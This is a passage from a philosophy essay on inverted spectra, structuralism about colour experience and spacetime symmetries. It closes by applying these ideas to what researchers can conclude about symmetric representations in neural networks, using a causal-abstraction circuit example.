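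Even with this addition, the two positions differ about Monday. The coarser content better explains her success that day, because it makes her claim true. Indeterminacy seems more natural when people already treat a sign as the name of one particular thing, but nothing has settled which thing it names.

### Colours and points of spacetime

Liu compares inverted colours with a puzzle in general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity. A model of the theory assigns distances and matter to a collection of spacetime points. We can make a second model by choosing a region, called the hole, and smoothly moving the matter and distances inside it together to different points, while leaving everything outside unchanged. If the original model satisfies Einstein's equations, so does the new one.

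A galaxy might pass through a point E inside the hole in the first model but miss it in the second. Since the two models are identical everywhere outside the hole, including at all earlier times, the theory doesn't seem to determine where the galaxy will go. This argument persuaded Einstein in late 1913 to look for a different kind of equation. He later rejected it, and physicists now usually say that the two models describe the same universe, because the galaxy has the same neighbours at the same distances in both and there is no further fact about which point it passes through.

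Liu matches the two subjects as follows:

| Colour | Spacetime |
|---|---|
| the quality of one colour | one spacetime point |
| the geometry of colour space | the geometry of spacetime |
| all colours shifted slightly | the hole argument |
| all colours inverted | Leibniz's world with east and west exchanged |
| belief in qualities apart from the geometry | belief in points apart from the geometry |

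The philosopher Gottfried Leibniz argued that God could have had no reason to create the world one way round rather than the other, so there were never two options. Liu similarly concludes that if two arrangements of colour qualities have the same geometry and the same connections with the brain, body and surroundings, they are one arrangement described twice.

If this is right, it proves more than the argument from symmetry. The hole argument doesn't need a symmetric spacetime, because the distances move along with the matter. Likewise, Liu's conclusion would apply to human colour experience even if no two colours could trade places. It would also rule out Palmer's suggestion that another person's experiences might be of a completely different kind.

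Liu grants that the step from "nobody could observe a difference" to "there is no difference" is an interpretation and does not follow from the physics, but thinks it is hard to accept the first claim and resist the second.

### When a symmetry isn't a redundancy

Physicists have a reason to take that step in the hole argument that doesn't carry over to colour. Earman explains it with electromagnetism in *Evaluating the Symmetry to Reality Inference*. Physicists can calculate electric and magnetic fields from quantities called potentials, and many different potentials give the same fields. Two sets of potentials can agree until noon, differ afterwards and satisfy the same laws throughout. If the potentials were real, the laws and the state of the world at noon wouldn't determine what happened next, but they do if only the fields are real. Physicists call this kind of symmetry a gauge symmetry.

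Rotating an electromagnetic field gives another field that obeys the same laws, but in this case determinism does not depend on whether the two count as the same. Earman thinks treating them as the same would be a serious mistake. The laws are the same in every direction, at every place and at every steady speed, yet actual fields vary from place to place and point in particular directions. If only what stayed the same under every change of direction, place and steady speed were real, most of this variation would be an illusion.

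The same inference has odd results for time. It implies that if the fundamental laws worked equally well backwards, the Second World War would still have come between the First World War and the Korean War, but there would be no fact about whether the First World War or the Korean War came first.

Earman also describes how someone can pick out a place without a structural description. In his example, Lucy says that the time is now and the place is where she stands, and then reports the electric field there. The same general description may be true of another place, but she isn't talking about that place. The woman in Cutter's puzzle can mean her own left in the same way.

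Treating red and green as different in themselves wouldn't leave the future undetermined, so Liu can't use the physicists' best reason for treating an arrangement and its inversion as the same. Liu can still appeal to simplicity, as Leibniz in effect did, but that is a weaker reason.

Earman admits that the line isn't sharp, because a clever reformulation can make an ordinary symmetry look like a gauge symmetry. Gomes (2025), in *Representational schemes for theories with symmetry*, defends the usual view that isomorphic models represent the same possibility. On this view, objects have no primitive "thisness" that could differ while all their qualities and relations stayed the same. But Gomes notes an exception in the other direction. In models where spacetime becomes flat far from all matter, physicists treat some transformations that still have an effect at that distance as leading to a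 different possibility. So even in general relativity, an isomorphism between two models doesn't always settle whether they represent the same possibility.

### Is there more to an experience than its relations?

Structuralists about experience think that once the relations among experiences are fixed, no further difference remains. *How-tests for consciousness and direct neurophenomenal structuralism* explains that, on this view, the experience of a shade of red is what it is because of how much it differs from the experience of every other shade. Lyre defends a detailed version in which an experience's place in a quality space completely determines its specific character, and the structure of the brain's activity mirrors that space.

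Lyre recognises that structure normally determines things only up to isomorphism. Three points that are 3, 4 and 5 metres apart can each be singled out by their distances from the others, but three equidistant points can't. A structuralist can therefore say what distinguishes each colour from the rest in an asymmetric colour space. In a symmetric one, two colours would still be two rather than one, like Black's spheres, but "her red is my green" wouldn't describe a real possibility.

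Lyre also has to say which relations count, because otherwise matches are too easy to find. Lyre proposes that some relations in space and time pass directly into the nervous system. For example, two successive touches at different spots on the arm excite different nerve fibres in the same order. This is a plausible way to connect the brain's structure with the world, but it doesn't settle which side is which, because a reflection preserves both the distance between the touches and their order.

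Realists reply that experience has a character that relations leave out. Chalmers (2012), in *Phenomenal Structuralism*, describes colour experiences by their positions on three axes. If the axes are red, blue and brightness, (1, 0, 1) is a pure red. If we swap the first two axes, the same numbers describe a pure blue, so we can't tell from the numbers alone which experience someone is having. A structuralist can look for further relations that distinguish the axes, but Chalmers expects the same problem to recur.

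In Frank Jackson's example, Mary is a scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room. She could learn every structural fact about other people's experiences of roses and still not know what it is like to see one. If she would learn something by seeing one, premise 1 is false of experience.

But Mary's problem does not depend on symmetry, since she would be no better off if colour space had none. If the argument works, it shows that structure leaves something out of every colour experience, not just those that a symmetry can exchange. If it fails, an inverted spectrum gives little independent support for realism, because a structuralist will deny that the inverted case is a separate possibility.

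Chalmers thinks that a consistent structuralist should deny that Mary learns any new truth, and Schoettle recommends doing so. Liu imagines a person with a mirror-symmetric colour space who looks at two patches and says they are different. When an experimenter removes both and brings one back, she can't say which it is. Liu recalls having much the same trouble with left and right as a child. The example makes it easier to believe that someone could know colours only through their differences. A realist could reply that each patch still looks some particular way to this person and that she just can't report it.

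The dispute matters for a science of consciousness. *Approaching the nature of consciousness through a phenomenal analysis of early vision* takes from Loorits three claims that are hard to reconcile: natural science can analyse all its objects in terms of structure, consciousness has something beyond structure, and natural science can explain consciousness. A structuralist gives up the second claim, while a realist keeps it and has to give up the first or the third.

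One less extreme view is the hypothesis, described by Fleming and Shea (2024), that relations make up only part of what an experience is like. Kob (2023), in *Exploring the role of structuralist methodology in the neuroscience of consciousness*, defends structuralism as a method that even sceptics about its philosophy can use, and Chalmers is sympathetic to something similar. Researchers can therefore compare people's colour similarities without first deciding whether similarities are all there is to colour experience. The stronger philosophical claim is still contested, for example by Negro (2025) in *Three arguments against metaphysical structuralism in consciousness research*.

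### Does the same answer apply to perception and to networks?

A realist about experience can still think that a thermostat's states have only coarse contents, or none. The realist's evidence is what people know about their own experience, and that doesn't show what a state represents about the world.

If someone puts different amounts of mercury in a hundred unmarked tubes, the mercury will rise to different levels in the same room. It would be silly to ask which tube is right, since each registers the temperature in its own way. On Morrison's theory of perception, Miriam's and Aaron's perceptions of the lemon can both be accurate for a similar reason, even though the lemon looks different to them.

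Morrison explains how such a reading gets its content by imagining Ruth, who can't feel heat or cold. She carries an unmarked tube of mercury around a draughty house, ranks the rooms by the mercury's height and calls the higher-ranked rooms "hotter". In time, her ranking matches differences in temperature better than it matches anything else, and she comes to represent those differences.

A ranking can also be wrong. In one visual illusion, two identical grey squares on different backgrounds look like different shades. Anyone who sees one as darker is mistaken about how they are related.

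Morrison calls this view structuralism, but it doesn't support premise 1. Ruth ranks particular rooms she has visited, and her mercury rises because those rooms are warm. If her liquid shrank as it warmed, the same rule would put the rooms in the opposite order, and "hotter" would match colder. The direction of her ranking therefore comes from contact with the world. Most perception involves such contact, so the argument against determinate content is usually weak there, except in cases like a perfectly symmetric observer.

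Whether there is a fact about which one a network's activations represent, the target or its mirror image, depends on how much of the network and its surroundings a researcher includes. A symmetry of a few hidden units may disappear once she includes the rest of the network or the camera that feeds it.

### What can a researcher claim after finding a symmetric structure?

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) gives three conditions for a state to represent a property in a task. The state must carry information about the property, the system must use that information to perform the task, and the state must be able to misrepresent the property.

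They apply these conditions to a test in which a child or a network gets a pair of shapes and a pair of faces. The correct answer is "yes" if both pairs match or if neither does. A circuit of three identical gates can solve it. Each gate outputs 1 when its two inputs are equal and 0 when they aren't. One gate compares the shapes, another compares the faces, and the last compares the two results.

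Geiger and colleagues assume that the circuit's inputs already have contents, and then ask what the intermediate states represent. Suppose we drop that assumption. Each face is either smiling or frowning, but nobody has said which expression the value 1 stands for.

| Face inputs | If 1 means smiling | If 1 means frowning | Output of the face gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | both smile | both frown | 1 |
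| 1, 0 | one of each | one of each | 0 |
| 0, 1 | one of each | one of each | 0 |
| 0, 0 | both frown | both smile | 1 |

Exchanging smiling and frowning is a symmetry of this circuit, so the structure doesn't determine which expression an input represents. On either reading, though, the gate outputs 1 when the expressions match. A researcher could therefore say that the output represents "the same expression" without knowing which expression it is.

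However, she would need to examine more than the last gate. That gate gives the same output if both of its inputs are flipped, so the gate alone is equally consistent with an input of 1 meaning "different". Even the face gate's output of 1 could mean "different" if the two faces could be coded in opposite ways. She can rule this out by showing that the same face produces the same input value in either position.

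The method used to find a structure can add further ambiguity. Geiger and colleagues report that no simple grouping of neurons in a trained network corresponded to the parts of this circuit, and that they found the circuit only after rotating the space of the neurons' activity. They point out that such results depend on which transformations researchers allow, since a very permissive choice would let almost any system count as performing almost any computation. If the allowed transformations include reversing a direction, a researcher can find a variable's mirror image as easily as the variable itself. Which of the two she reports may then depend on where her search started.

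Errors can help narrow the choice of interpretation, but not between mirror images. Suppose a network treats one pair of different faces as if they matched. Geiger and colleagues note that a more complicated circuit, with an exception for that pair, would fit the network perfectly, and under that circuit the network makes no mistake. To say that the network misrepresents the pair, a researcher needs a reason to prefer the simpler circuit, such as better predictions or signs that the wider system treats the answer as a mistake. The smiling and frowning readings are equally simple and imply the same errors, so simplicity won't help her choose between them.

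After finding a symmetric structure, a researcher may report the relations among the states. If changing the states changes the network's answers as predicted, she may add that the network uses those relations. She may also attribute any content that the symmetry leaves unchanged, such as "the faces match". To say that a state represents smiling, she should trace it to an input or output whose content is already settled, and explain what settled it. If she can't, she should report only that the state represents one of the two expressions, because nothing the network gets right or wrong would support a more specific claim.
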